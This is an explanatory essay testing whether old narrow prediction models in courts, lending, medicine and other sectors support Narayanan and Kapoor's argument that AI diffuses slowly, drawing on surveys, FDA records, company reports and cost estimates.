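# Do long-lived narrow machine-learning systems show that AI spreads slowly?

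## What is the argument from old narrow models to slow AI diffusion?

Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use statistical models to predict what individual people will do or what will happen to them. Most of those models are simple and rest on methods that are decades old. A criminal risk score is a typical case. Its developers pick a short list of facts about a defendant, age and earlier convictions for instance, and fit a regression to the records of past defendants. The regression gives each fact a weight. In logistic regression, the common version for yes-or-no outcomes, the score for a new defendant is

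p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a fact, each b after the first is the weight on that fact (b₀ is a constant), and p is the estimated probability of, say, a new arrest. Anyone with the weights and a pocket calculator can work out why one defendant scored higher than another. The model can do nothing else.

The AI company OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Nine days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains that include chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still thought poorly of its software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They left out government work, where many of the old risk scores run, because they wanted the domains where the best models matter most.

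An influential argument about AI starts from the fact that old narrow models and the newest AI are in use at the same time. If institutions that make important decisions still rely on regression, they may also be slow to adopt the newest AI, and society would then have longer to prepare than the speed of laboratory progress suggests. The evidence about regression comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who used it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

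A narrow model does the one task its developers built and validated it for, such as scoring loan applications or flagging card fraud. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and that they or their customers use or adapt for many tasks. A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-6.2 Astra is a frontier system in late 2026, but it will stop being one as developers release more capable systems. A legacy system is one that stays in use after newer methods for the same task have become available. Narrowness depends on scope, not age, so a fraud model that a bank built this month with the latest methods would still be narrow. The regression-based risk scores are both narrow models and legacy systems.

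### The normal technology view and its stages

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people should understand and govern AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, a position known as the normal technology view. They still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They offer the view as a description of AI today, a forecast, and advice on how to treat the technology. They contrast it with the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

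The forecast depends on distinguishing invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often blur together as "AI progress". Narayanan and Kapoor define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the social process by which adoption rises and people reorganise work around the technology. For a disruptive enough technology, diffusion can also require new laws and norms. Each of the four has its own speed limits, so a burst of invention may be a poor guide to when the economic effects will arrive.

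Their historical model is the electric factory. Following the economic historian Paul David, they point out that for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little efficiency until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how firms hired and trained them. Firms couldn't work out these changes from the design of the dynamo and had to find them by experiment, industry by industry.

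The stages also feed back into one another. Developers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads to improve the technology, but they needed better technology to gather more experience safely. This loop took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar loop in a few hours because its mistakes posed no safety risk.

In his slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into two stages, early adoption and adaptation. For each stage, he gives an example of it, a way to measure it, and the factors that slow it down.

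| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether the tool helps professionals | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users' learning curves |
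| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Astra's result on GDPx belongs in the first row. On this scheme it is no measure of anything in the rows below.

### The passage on regression models

The essay uses the old risk scores as evidence about the lower half of that table, for decisions with serious consequences for people. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors had earlier listed about 50 applications of what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future behaviour or outcomes. The list includes predicting criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment.

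Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these applications use decades-old techniques. The models are simple and interpretable, usually regressions, and use relatively few features, chosen by hand. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, are rare. Transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, are absent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation across this broad set of domains.

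Narayanan and Kapoor stress safety as the explanation for the lag. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to foresee every condition it will meet in use. Their example is a sepsis-prediction tool from the hospital-software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators often enforce the resulting caution, for instance through US supervision of medical devices or the EU's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. But they call for more empirical work on the lag and its causes, and describe what they have analysed so far as "consistent with" strong speed limits that come from safety.

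### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, with the joints showing, the argument from these models to a conclusion about society goes like this:

1. Narrow models persist in consequential uses.
2. They persist because institutions change slowly.
3. So more capable AI will also spread slowly.
4. The benefits and risks of AI arise mainly from its deployment.
5. So society has time to adapt.

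Narayanan and Kapoor never set it out in this form. Some of the steps are theirs and some are a reader's reconstruction.

They claim that narrow models persist (step 1) in the applications they surveyed. Step 2 reflects their view only in part, because it combines two explanations that they keep separate. For the risk scores, they stress the difficulty of validating complex models. They introduce the further claim that organisations and institutions adapt slowly when discussing AI outside safety-critical areas, and they support it with the history of electricity. Using slow institutional change to explain why the regression models persist merges the two explanations. This is a natural inference, since regulators and validation procedures are institutions too, but it is the reader's rather than theirs.

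They assert that more capable AI will diffuse slowly (step 3), and they say their argument applies even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily. But they don't derive this from old narrow models alone. They also rely heavily on the electric factory, the self-driving car, and the tacit knowledge inside organisations, which nobody has written down in a form that a model could learn from. The "so" at the start of step 3 is therefore a reconstruction of their reasoning, although the forecast that follows it is theirs.

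Narayanan and Kapoor limit that forecast to the period before "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the *AI 2027* team, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Both groups agreed that diffusion will stay fairly gradual until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build such a system in the laboratory alone, without a long feedback loop with the real world. If someone nevertheless develops and deploys one in the next decade, they accept that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

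Step 4, the claim that deployment is the main source of benefits and risks, comes directly from the April 2025 essay, which states it in nearly those words. The essay concludes from this that the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to the question of impacts.

Readers contribute more to the conclusion that society has time to adapt (step 5) than to any other step. Narayanan comes closest to it in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He says that if the transformation took a year or two, ordinary policies such as helping people retrain would be useless, because nothing could happen fast enough. He expects it to take decades, so he thinks the normal tools of policymaking can work. But he adds the condition that researchers and policymakers respond faster than they did to social media, when they took well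 over a decade to catch up after its massive effects began. The essay also says that the slow pace of regulation is a problem even if diffusion never accelerates. The interview and the essay therefore claim that ordinary policy can cope if it improves, which is weaker than saying that society has time to adapt to every kind of risk.

### Why the economic and safety arguments come apart

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published five months after the essay, clarifies a point that matters a good deal for that last step. It separates the view's implications for the economy and labour from its implications for safety, and explains that the arguments behind the two share a few premises but are largely different. The economic argument is that better models will not by themselves overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people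 can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system act as its developers and users intend, and that this control does not look particularly hard to achieve. Because the two arguments overlap so little, Narayanan and Kapoor say, someone can coherently accept one and reject the other, or stay undecided about it.

The journalist Derek Thompson took that position, agreeing with Kapoor and Narayanan about the slow effects on jobs but disagreeing about cyber and biological risks. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they restated the basis of each argument. Their labour-market argument rests on the speed of diffusion, while their misuse argument rests on resilience and the balance between offence and defence. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand,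 limit and recover from harm, and the balance is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They say an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

The first three steps are part of the economic argument and concern how long hospitals, courts and firms take to change the way they work. In the essay, slow diffusion supports the claim that workers, employers and the governments that look after them will have years to adjust. "Time to adapt" in step 5 therefore refers to economic adjustment, not to safety in general. The essay gives different reasons for its view of misuse, and the regression models are not evidence for them. Someone could accept everything the essay reports about risk scores and still think a catastrophic attack is close.

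The word "deployment" in step 4 makes it easy to miss that the argument has changed subject. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A developer can put a new capability into a product with hundreds of millions of users almost at once, while the users' habits and the organisations they work in change slowly or not at all. An example of deployment is the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to anyone paying $20 a month, which OpenAI's Noam Brown announced in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It would be diffusion if courts across a country replaced their risk scores with such a model, retrained their staff and rewrote their rules to suit. How much time we can expect under step 5 depends on whether a given risk requires only deployment or also diffusion.

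Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety does rely partly on gradual adoption. On misalignment, they argue that an organisation would try a system in less critical work long before trusting it with consequential decisions, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. They also concede that safety regulation would be harder if adoption outpaced regulators, and say that as of April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. A reader who reaches step 5 from either of these points therefore has more support from Narayanan and Kapoor than one who reaches it from misuse.

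The essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require deeper analysis. Its argument that AI will spread slowly in settings such as courts and hospitals therefore does not extend to armed forces.

Of the five steps, 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Anyone can check step 1, that narrow models persist, by looking at what organisations run. Step 2 is a causal claim about why they persist, so testing it requires evidence of what organisations considered when they kept their old models, not just a count of those models. Step 4, that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, is a generalisation for which the record of AI incidents is relevant evidence. Steps 3 and 5 are inferences. Step 3 extends a pattern from narrow prediction to general-purpose systems, and surveys of adoption can test its conclusion independently of the old models.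 Step 5 combines slow diffusion with the claim about deployment, and it holds only if the deployments that cause harm are also the slow ones.

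## Where do narrow models still run, and where have they been replaced?

No single register records which methods organisations run. The evidence on whether narrow models persist in consequential uses comes from a literature review by critics of predictive software, a survey of British financial firms, a US regulator's list of medical devices, and some companies' accounts of their own systems. These sources had different purposes, so their numbers can't be combined into one total. In places they also conflict with the account in *AI as Normal Technology*.

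### The list behind the claim about regression

Narayanan and Kapoor took their list of about 50 applications from a paper they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) argued that people should treat all predictive-optimisation software as illegitimate until its developers justify it.

The class excludes much other decision-making software. PredPol is outside it because it picks areas for police patrols and doesn't make decisions about individuals. Indiana's welfare eligibility system applies handwritten rules, so it isn't machine learning. Automated grading of the TOEFL English test learns from human graders' past marks but doesn't predict future outcomes.

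The four searched for examples in places likely to feature notable applications. They read the top 100 results for the word "algorithm" in the New York Times and the first page of results on Rest of World, an international technology news site. They selected papers with real-world applications from NeurIPS 2021, a prominent machine-learning conference. They also took the contests with rewards above $50,000 and the 70 most popular datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, and checked their list against an industry report and two reports from non-profits. In total, they reviewed 387 sources and identified 47 applications.

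Wang and colleagues included an application in their list if it had a real-world example, if Kaggle had a dataset or contest for the task, or if an academic paper mentioned it as a potential use, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone runs such a model. They call the 47 entries "potential applications", and some, notably recommender systems, don't quite fit their own definition.

The eight applications that Wang and colleagues studied closely are firmer evidence, because they chose only ones that were still in use and documented well enough to criticise. The table combines the decisions listed on their project page with details of each model from the February 2023 draft of their paper.

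| Tool | Decision it informs | What the draft reports about the model |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Northpointe, now Equivant) | Release or bail before trial | Access to 137 features; type not given |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment | A random forest planned as an addition; original type not given |
| HireVue | Whom to interview or hire | Needs data on 400 people in the job; type not given |
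| EAB Navigate | Which students get extra help | A separate model for each college; type not given |
| Upstart | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Over 1,600 data points; type not given |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Whether to send a welfare check | Random forests, with language processing |
| Optum ImpactPro | Who enters a programme for high-risk patients | Accounts for about 30% of the variation in costs; type not given |
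| Velogica (SCOR) | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what price | Type not given |

This is odd support for the claim that most such tools are regressions on a few handmade features. The draft doesn't count model types. It names the type for only two of the eight tools, and both are random forests, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as rare. And 137 or 1,600 inputs is not a small set. The claim about regression appears in the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which says "in most cases" but gives no count. It may well be right, since Narayanan and Kapoor had gone through the sources, and vendors who don't disclose their models could easily be selling regressions. But readers can't check the claim from the draft and have to rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's knowledge of the sources.

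Wang and colleagues were testing whether seven objections, for instance that the training data rarely match the people the tool will be used on, apply across the whole class. Severe, widespread and well-documented cases suit that purpose, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of the world's predictive models use which method, since a fraud filter that nobody complains about would seldom be reported in the New York Times. Wang and colleagues also didn't record when each organisation installed its model or what it had used before. They finished their second pass through the sources in February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT, so the review misses nearly the whole period of commercial foundation models.

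### Courts and child protection

Criminal-justice tools come closest to the essay's description. Over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessments before trial, and the best-known instruments are old by computing standards. Northpointe's documentation for COMPAS mentions calibration data from 2004 and 2005. Courts nationwide use the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which was built and validated on a small sample of Ohio defendants. The Public Safety Assessment draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. The COMPAS formula is proprietary, but Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which a linear model with only two features did nearly as well as COMPAS.

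Many risk tools are scoring systems, which are even simpler than the regression formula. A scoring system adds or subtracts points for a handful of facts, and the user reads the risk off the total. Rudin and Ustun's *Optimized Scoring Systems* describes this form as a century old, yet it presents two new algorithms for producing such scores, SLIM and RiskSLIM. Both treat the choice of points as an integer optimisation problem and can guarantee how close the answer is to the best possible one. They have medical and judicial applications.

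A model's age can refer to its form, its fitting method, its data or its installation. If a court adopted a RiskSLIM score this year, the score's form would date from the early twentieth century, its fitting method from the twenty-first, and its data from whichever years the court's records cover. A researcher counting "old models" would probably include it, even though it was newly installed. The essay's phrase "decades-old statistical techniques" describes the technique and doesn't indicate how recently anyone rebuilt the tool.

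Child protection offers a small example of a newer method arriving in months rather than decades. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh, helps call screeners decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. In 2017 its creators reported that it was 77% accurate at predicting whether a child would enter care within two years of an investigation. They planned to add a random forest when they rebuilt the tool after six months, to flag cases for mandatory investigation, and reported that it was 88% accurate. Their later study found the original estimates too optimistic because of data leakage: the test had included information the tool would not have in real use.

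Some organisations have also dropped tools without replacing them with more advanced ones. Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool similar to Allegheny's after critics published evidence of racial bias in the Pennsylvania tool. In 2021, after a public outcry, HireVue stopped selling its analysis of job candidates' faces but kept selling its other assessments. The product it dropped was presumably among its more technically ambitious. Measuring only how long new methods take to displace old ones leaves out cases like these.

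### Lending and the rest of finance

Consumer lending in the United States still relies heavily on FICO credit scores. FICO tried more complex machine-learning models but, according to Wang and colleagues, found them only slightly better than regression and kept regression because people can interpret it. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, also list lending among the domains that have adopted simple risk scores. FICO is the best-documented case of a major developer keeping an old method after comparing it with newer ones, rather than because it never made the comparison.

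Upstart, an online lending platform, feeds over 1,600 data points into its model, including which college an applicant attended, and reports that 73% of its loans are fully automated. The model also uses the applicant's credit score, which is itself the output of an older model, so an inventory of methods would have to record both. I expect this to be common wherever many firms share an old score as a standard, but nobody seems to have counted how often it happens.

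The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) has the widest count of methods. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, and three quarters of the firms already used AI. Gradient boosting was by far the most common type of model, with 32% of all reported uses. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier trees. Transformers came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees. Linear models, which include regression, appear only among "other notable examples".

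The methods British financial firms use are fairly old, but they are more complex than simple regressions. Gradient boosting dates from around 2000, but a model can contain hundreds of decision trees, too many to work through with a pocket calculator. Of the firms that use AI, 81% apply some explanation method to their models, typically one that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

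The survey may well miss the oldest models, though, because it defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and a bank that has run a logistic scorecard since the 1990s might not think of it as AI. The survey also counts uses rather than decisions, so a scorecard that handles every mortgage application counts the same as a tool that three people in the legal department use once a week.

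Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses and transformers for only 10%, although most foundation models are transformers. The two figures come from separate questions, and firms could also report a model as "third-party or proprietary", which may explain part of the gap. Foundation models were most common in legal departments (29% of uses) and human resources (28%), where many probably had no older predictive model to replace.

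Firms also rated how much each use mattered to their business, and gave the top rating to 16% of all uses and 12% of foundation-model uses. Top-rated foundation-model uses therefore made up about 2% of all uses, and roughly one in eight of the top-rated ones. That is more than the essay's phrase for modern methods in predictive optimisation, "nowhere to be found", would suggest. But the rating reflects importance to the firm, not to the customer, and a quarter of the top-rated foundation-model uses were in operations and IT. How many of them decide whether a person gets a loan can't be determined from the survey.

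These answers are two years old. A more recent worldwide survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, lists fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) as the leading uses of AI in risk and compliance. A regression, a boosted set of trees or a transformer could serve either purpose, so the newer figures don't show whether the methods have changed since the earlier answers.

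### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,614 entries from September 1995 to June 2026. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, or about 35% a year. Three fifths of all entries date from 2023 or later. Radiology accounts for 76% of all entries.

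Most of these devices are narrow. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classifies 57.5% of 1,357 FDA listings as interpreting images or signals, and 28% as supporting clinical decisions or making predictions. The second group is the closest medical equivalent to the court and credit scores. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and also found that image analysis was the most common use, though its share had recently declined.

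The FDA list doesn't include the method each device uses. Its six fields are the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code. Someone who wanted to know how many devices use regression would have to read the individual summaries, and manufacturers may not have disclosed the method there. The list's growth since 2016 coincides with the spread of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in image analysis, so a large shift in method is likely.

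The list also shows authorisations, not use in hospitals. A new version of a product can appear as a separate entry, and 1,195 devices remained after Alshahrani tried to merge duplicates. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging systems with AI built in, so a hospital that replaces a worn-out scanner may acquire AI without intending to.

About 96% of the entries went through a regulatory route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Alshahrani cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues that traced these comparisons back from AI devices and found that many chains led to devices with no AI. An established purpose seems to help a new method reach the market.

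Foundation models are harder to find in the American records. On a 2025 copy of its list page, the FDA promised only to explore ways of tagging devices that incorporate them. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on how it should regulate devices built on generative AI. In Europe, *Prof Valmed*, a tool that answers clinicians' questions by searching guidelines and published literature, received approval in 2025 as a medical device of moderate risk. It uses ChatGPT 4.0, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* identifies it as the first large language model with formal approval of this kind. The approval came about two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One product is weak evidence of a general rate, but it shows that certification in a regulated field needn't take decades.

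### Where newer methods have taken over

Machine translation completely changed methods. Google Translate ran for ten years on a phrase-based statistical method, which split a sentence into short phrases, found likely translations for each and assembled them. In September 2014 the Google researchers Sutskever, Vinyals and Le published a neural network that read a whole sentence and then produced the translation word by word. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a production version, and Google immediately moved its Chinese-to-English service to it. On isolated simple sentences, human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average in the new system's translations than in the phrase-based system's.

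Online shops have replaced models at a similar speed. Alibaba's recommender had used Wide & Deep, a neural design that Google published in 2016 and that took little account of the order in which a shopper clicked on things. *Behavior Sequence Transformer for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes its replacement, a transformer that processes the clicks as a sequence. In a live test, the rate at which shoppers clicked on recommended items was 7.57% higher than with the old system. The replacement came three years after Wide & Deep was published and less than two years after the transformer was introduced.

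Replacing narrow models took longer in payment fraud detection. The payments company Stripe had trained a separate model for each task, using selected features such as the postcode or the type of card. In May 2025, nearly eight years after the first transformer paper, it announced a single network that had learned from tens of billions of transactions, much as a language model learns from text. By Stripe's own figures, its detection of card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers with small purchases, rose from 59% to 97% for attacks on its large customers. The detection rate doesn't measure how many honest payments the model stopped.

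Meta's advertising business uses old and new models together. In 2025 the company described GEM, a very large model that predicts which advertisements people will respond to, and credited it with raising advertising conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted) by 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed. Meta uses GEM largely to help train the smaller models that choose the advertisements users see, which stay in service and improve as a result.

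These cases are evidence against any general claim that new methods take decades to reach predictive systems. But they aren't a representative sample, because companies publish the replacements that worked. Unlike a regional bank or a county court, all four firms also run enormous digital services where a gain of a few per cent is worth a lot of money and shows up within weeks.

In most of these cases the method changed but the purpose stayed the same, so they don't show general-purpose AI taking over either. Alibaba's transformer ranks products, and GEM, though large, predicts responses to advertisements. Both are narrow models if narrowness is defined by scope. Even Google's 2016 neural system could only translate. Stripe's network is harder to classify because it serves several tasks, but all of them concern payments.

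In translation, a general model can now do the work of a specialised one, so both the method and the scope have changed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that large language models have made it "relatively trivial" to develop a translation application. In social media recommender systems, by contrast, they say the models have become more general, but engineers still write the business logic and other surrounding components by hand, which together can total around a million lines of code. A company can replace the model in such a system and leave most of the rest as it was.

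Systems with narrow purposes persist almost everywhere in this evidence, including at firms with some of the most advanced machine learning in the world. Old and simple methods persist in fewer places, and the best-supported examples are courts and consumer credit scores. Only the persistence of old methods could be a sign of slow diffusion, because a company that runs a new transformer to rank advertisements has adopted the new method, however narrow the job.

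### The record by sector

In the table, "undocumented" means that the surveys, lists and papers discussed above don't establish the point.

| Sector | Dominant method | Age | Signs of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Simple scores and regressions, according to Narayanan and Kapoor; no count | Scoring form about a century old; some COMPAS data from 2004–5 | Undocumented |
| Child protection | Undocumented | Allegheny's tool was in use by 2017 | Random forest planned within six months; Oregon withdrew its tool |
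| Consumer credit scores | Regression at FICO | Decades-old method | FICO tested complex models and declined them; Upstart uses over 1,600 data points |
| Life insurance | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| UK finance as a whole | Gradient boosting (32% of AI uses) | Method from around 2000; age of installed models undocumented | Foundation models at 17% of uses in 2024; how many replaced older models is undocumented |
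| US medical devices | Undocumented in the FDA list; mostly image and signal interpretation by function | Three fifths of authorisations since 2023 | Rapid growth; use in hospitals undocumented |
| Recommendation and advertising | Neural networks, including transformers, at Alibaba and Meta; smaller firms undocumented | Alibaba's transformer from 2019, Meta's GEM from 2025 | Strong at the largest firms, with the purpose still narrow |
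| Payment fraud | Undocumented across the industry | Stripe's network from 2025 | One large replacement, on the company's own figures |
| Translation | Neural networks | In production at Google since 2016 | Phrase-based system replaced; language models now do the task too |

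## Why do organisations keep narrow models?

An organisation like FICO can have four different reasons for keeping an old narrow model. The model may predict almost as well as any alternative, or it may be much cheaper and faster to run. Laws and validation rules may slow the approval of a replacement, or the replacement may require changes to data, contracts and other software. These reasons often operate together, but they have different implications for how fast institutions adopt technology that would help them.

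### Adequacy on tables of data

A model that predicts loan defaults uses a table with a row for each borrower and columns for details such as income, debts and late payments. Whether someone repays also depends on events that no column records, such as losing a job next year. Once a method has extracted most of the information in the columns, a more sophisticated method can improve the predictions only a little. The two-feature model that nearly matched COMPAS is an extreme example of this.

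Researchers often use the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well such a model ranks people. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

For years boosted decision trees were the leading method for making predictions from tables. Their strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models. Developers train a transformer on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. A user then gives the trained network a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with new cases, and the network predicts the new outcomes, so the user doesn't have to fit a separate model. The best-known series is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs.

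In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, ranging from 1,000 loans to over half a million. They tuned the conventional methods but left the foundation models at their default settings. TabPFN-3 came first, with an average AUC of 0.764. The best conventional method, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost, reached 0.750. Given 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, TabPFN-3 would correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in about 14 more pairs than CatBoost. The advantage was small but consistent, as foundation models came top in 57 of the 70 test rounds and TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 had a wider lead on the harder task of predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose, where it accounted for 54% of the variation and CatBoost for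 49%.

The same comparison gives lenders a reason to hesitate. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression had almost no overall bias. The bias matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but it is serious for a bank that uses the estimates to manage its risk. However, Baesens and colleagues note that banks can recalibrate the estimates afterwards.

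TabArena, a benchmark with tables from many fields, shows how recently foundation models overtook boosted trees. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept the 51 that met their standards. They rank methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabArena* (2025) found that boosted trees were still strong contenders and that foundation models excelled on the smaller datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. It also reports that the best version of TabPFN-3.5 came first of 89 and beat the strongest method that isn't a foundation model in 96% of comparisons.

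Those are the developer's own figures, and Frank Hutter, one of TabArena's seven authors, is affiliated with Prior Labs. But a competitor's results support the same conclusion. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed their own tabular foundation model eleventh of 99 on TabArena and reported that TabPFN-3.5 still outperformed it at predicting numerical values on BeyondArena, a more varied benchmark.

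An Elo lead reflects how often a method wins, not by how much, so a 96% win rate is compatible with margins as thin as those in the credit data. TabArena also leaves out training sets of more than 250,000 rows and tasks where the new cases come from a later period or a different group than the training data. Organisations face such tasks all the time. A bank judges this year's applicants using data on last year's borrowers, and a hospital may buy a model developed without data on its patients. BeyondArena includes these tasks, and Prior Labs concedes that tuned conventional neural networks still did best there on later periods, new groups and large tables. When Prior Labs excluded tables of more than 100,000 rows, its own model matched the best rivals on later periods and new groups.

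Boosted trees therefore remain close to the best available method for many tabular datasets, and the models that now beat them on standard benchmarks are very new. A bank that still uses boosted trees in late 2026 is perhaps a year or two behind the research. Plain regression is harder to defend as good enough, because organisations have been able to compare it with boosted trees for about 25 years. That defence holds only where someone has checked that the difference in performance is small, as FICO did.

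### Running cost and delay

A hypothetical card issuer checks a million payments a day for fraud. Its current model has 1,000 boosted trees, each six levels deep, so scoring a payment takes roughly 7,000 simple steps. At a cautious 100 million steps a second, one processor core could score the day's payments in 70 seconds. The issuer would want two small servers running all day in case one failed. At an assumed 25 cents an hour each, they would cost $12 a day.

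Providers of language models usually charge by the token, a word or a fragment of one. The daily bill is

cost = N × (i × pᵢ + o × pₒ) / 1,000,000

where N is the number of payments, i and o are the tokens that go in and come out for each payment, and pᵢ and pₒ are the prices per million tokens. Suppose the instructions, the payment details and the customer's recent history come to 1,000 tokens. The prices in the table are round assumptions, not any provider's quotation, and a reader can put a current list price into the formula instead.

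| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Tokens out per payment | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | None | None | $12 |
| Cheap language model, score only | $1 / $5 | 10 | $1,050 |
| Cheap language model with written reasoning | $1 / $5 | 500 | $3,500 |
| Expensive language model with written reasoning | $5 / $25 | 500 | $17,500 |

The cheapest language model costs almost 90 times as much as the trees, but the issuer should care more about what it gets for the money. If the trees miss one fraudulent payment in every thousand, and the average fraud is $50, the issuer loses $50,000 a day. The cheap model, returning only a score, would pay for itself by preventing about 2% of that loss, while the expensive one would have to prevent 35%. Cost keeps the old model in place mainly when the new one isn't much more accurate, so it tends to matter most where the old model is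 already adequate.

Delay is harder to fix with money. The shopper is waiting at the till, so the issuer might allow the fraud check a tenth of a second. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second needs five seconds to write 500 tokens, while the trees need less than a thousandth of a second to check a payment. The issuer could sensibly use both. The trees would check every payment, and the language model would review the most suspicious 1% more slowly, at a cost of $175 a day. The issuer would then have adopted a frontier system and still have a good reason to keep its narrow one.

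Tabular foundation models are much closer to practical use here. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a prediction time of about 1.5 seconds per 1,000 rows on TabArena, or 26 minutes for a million payments. Its successor can score a new case in well under a second once it has processed the table of past cases, but that table can hold at most a million rows, and this issuer would fill it in a day.

### Validation and law

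In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the best-known rules on bank models, a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 that banks had worked from for 15 years. Under their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice for an important model includes documenting it, testing it, having independent experts challenge its assumptions, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it once it is in use. The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex models. A bank that moves from a regression with 12 variables to a model made of 1,000 decision trees therefore has more work to do before it can use the new model. The same principles cover models from outside vendors, who may refuse to disclose their code, data or methods.

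The guidance is less of a barrier than it may sound, because it sets no enforceable standards and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, so a bank that wants to use a language model to assess loans has to choose suitable controls itself. Cautious banks could wait as a result, while bolder ones could move faster.

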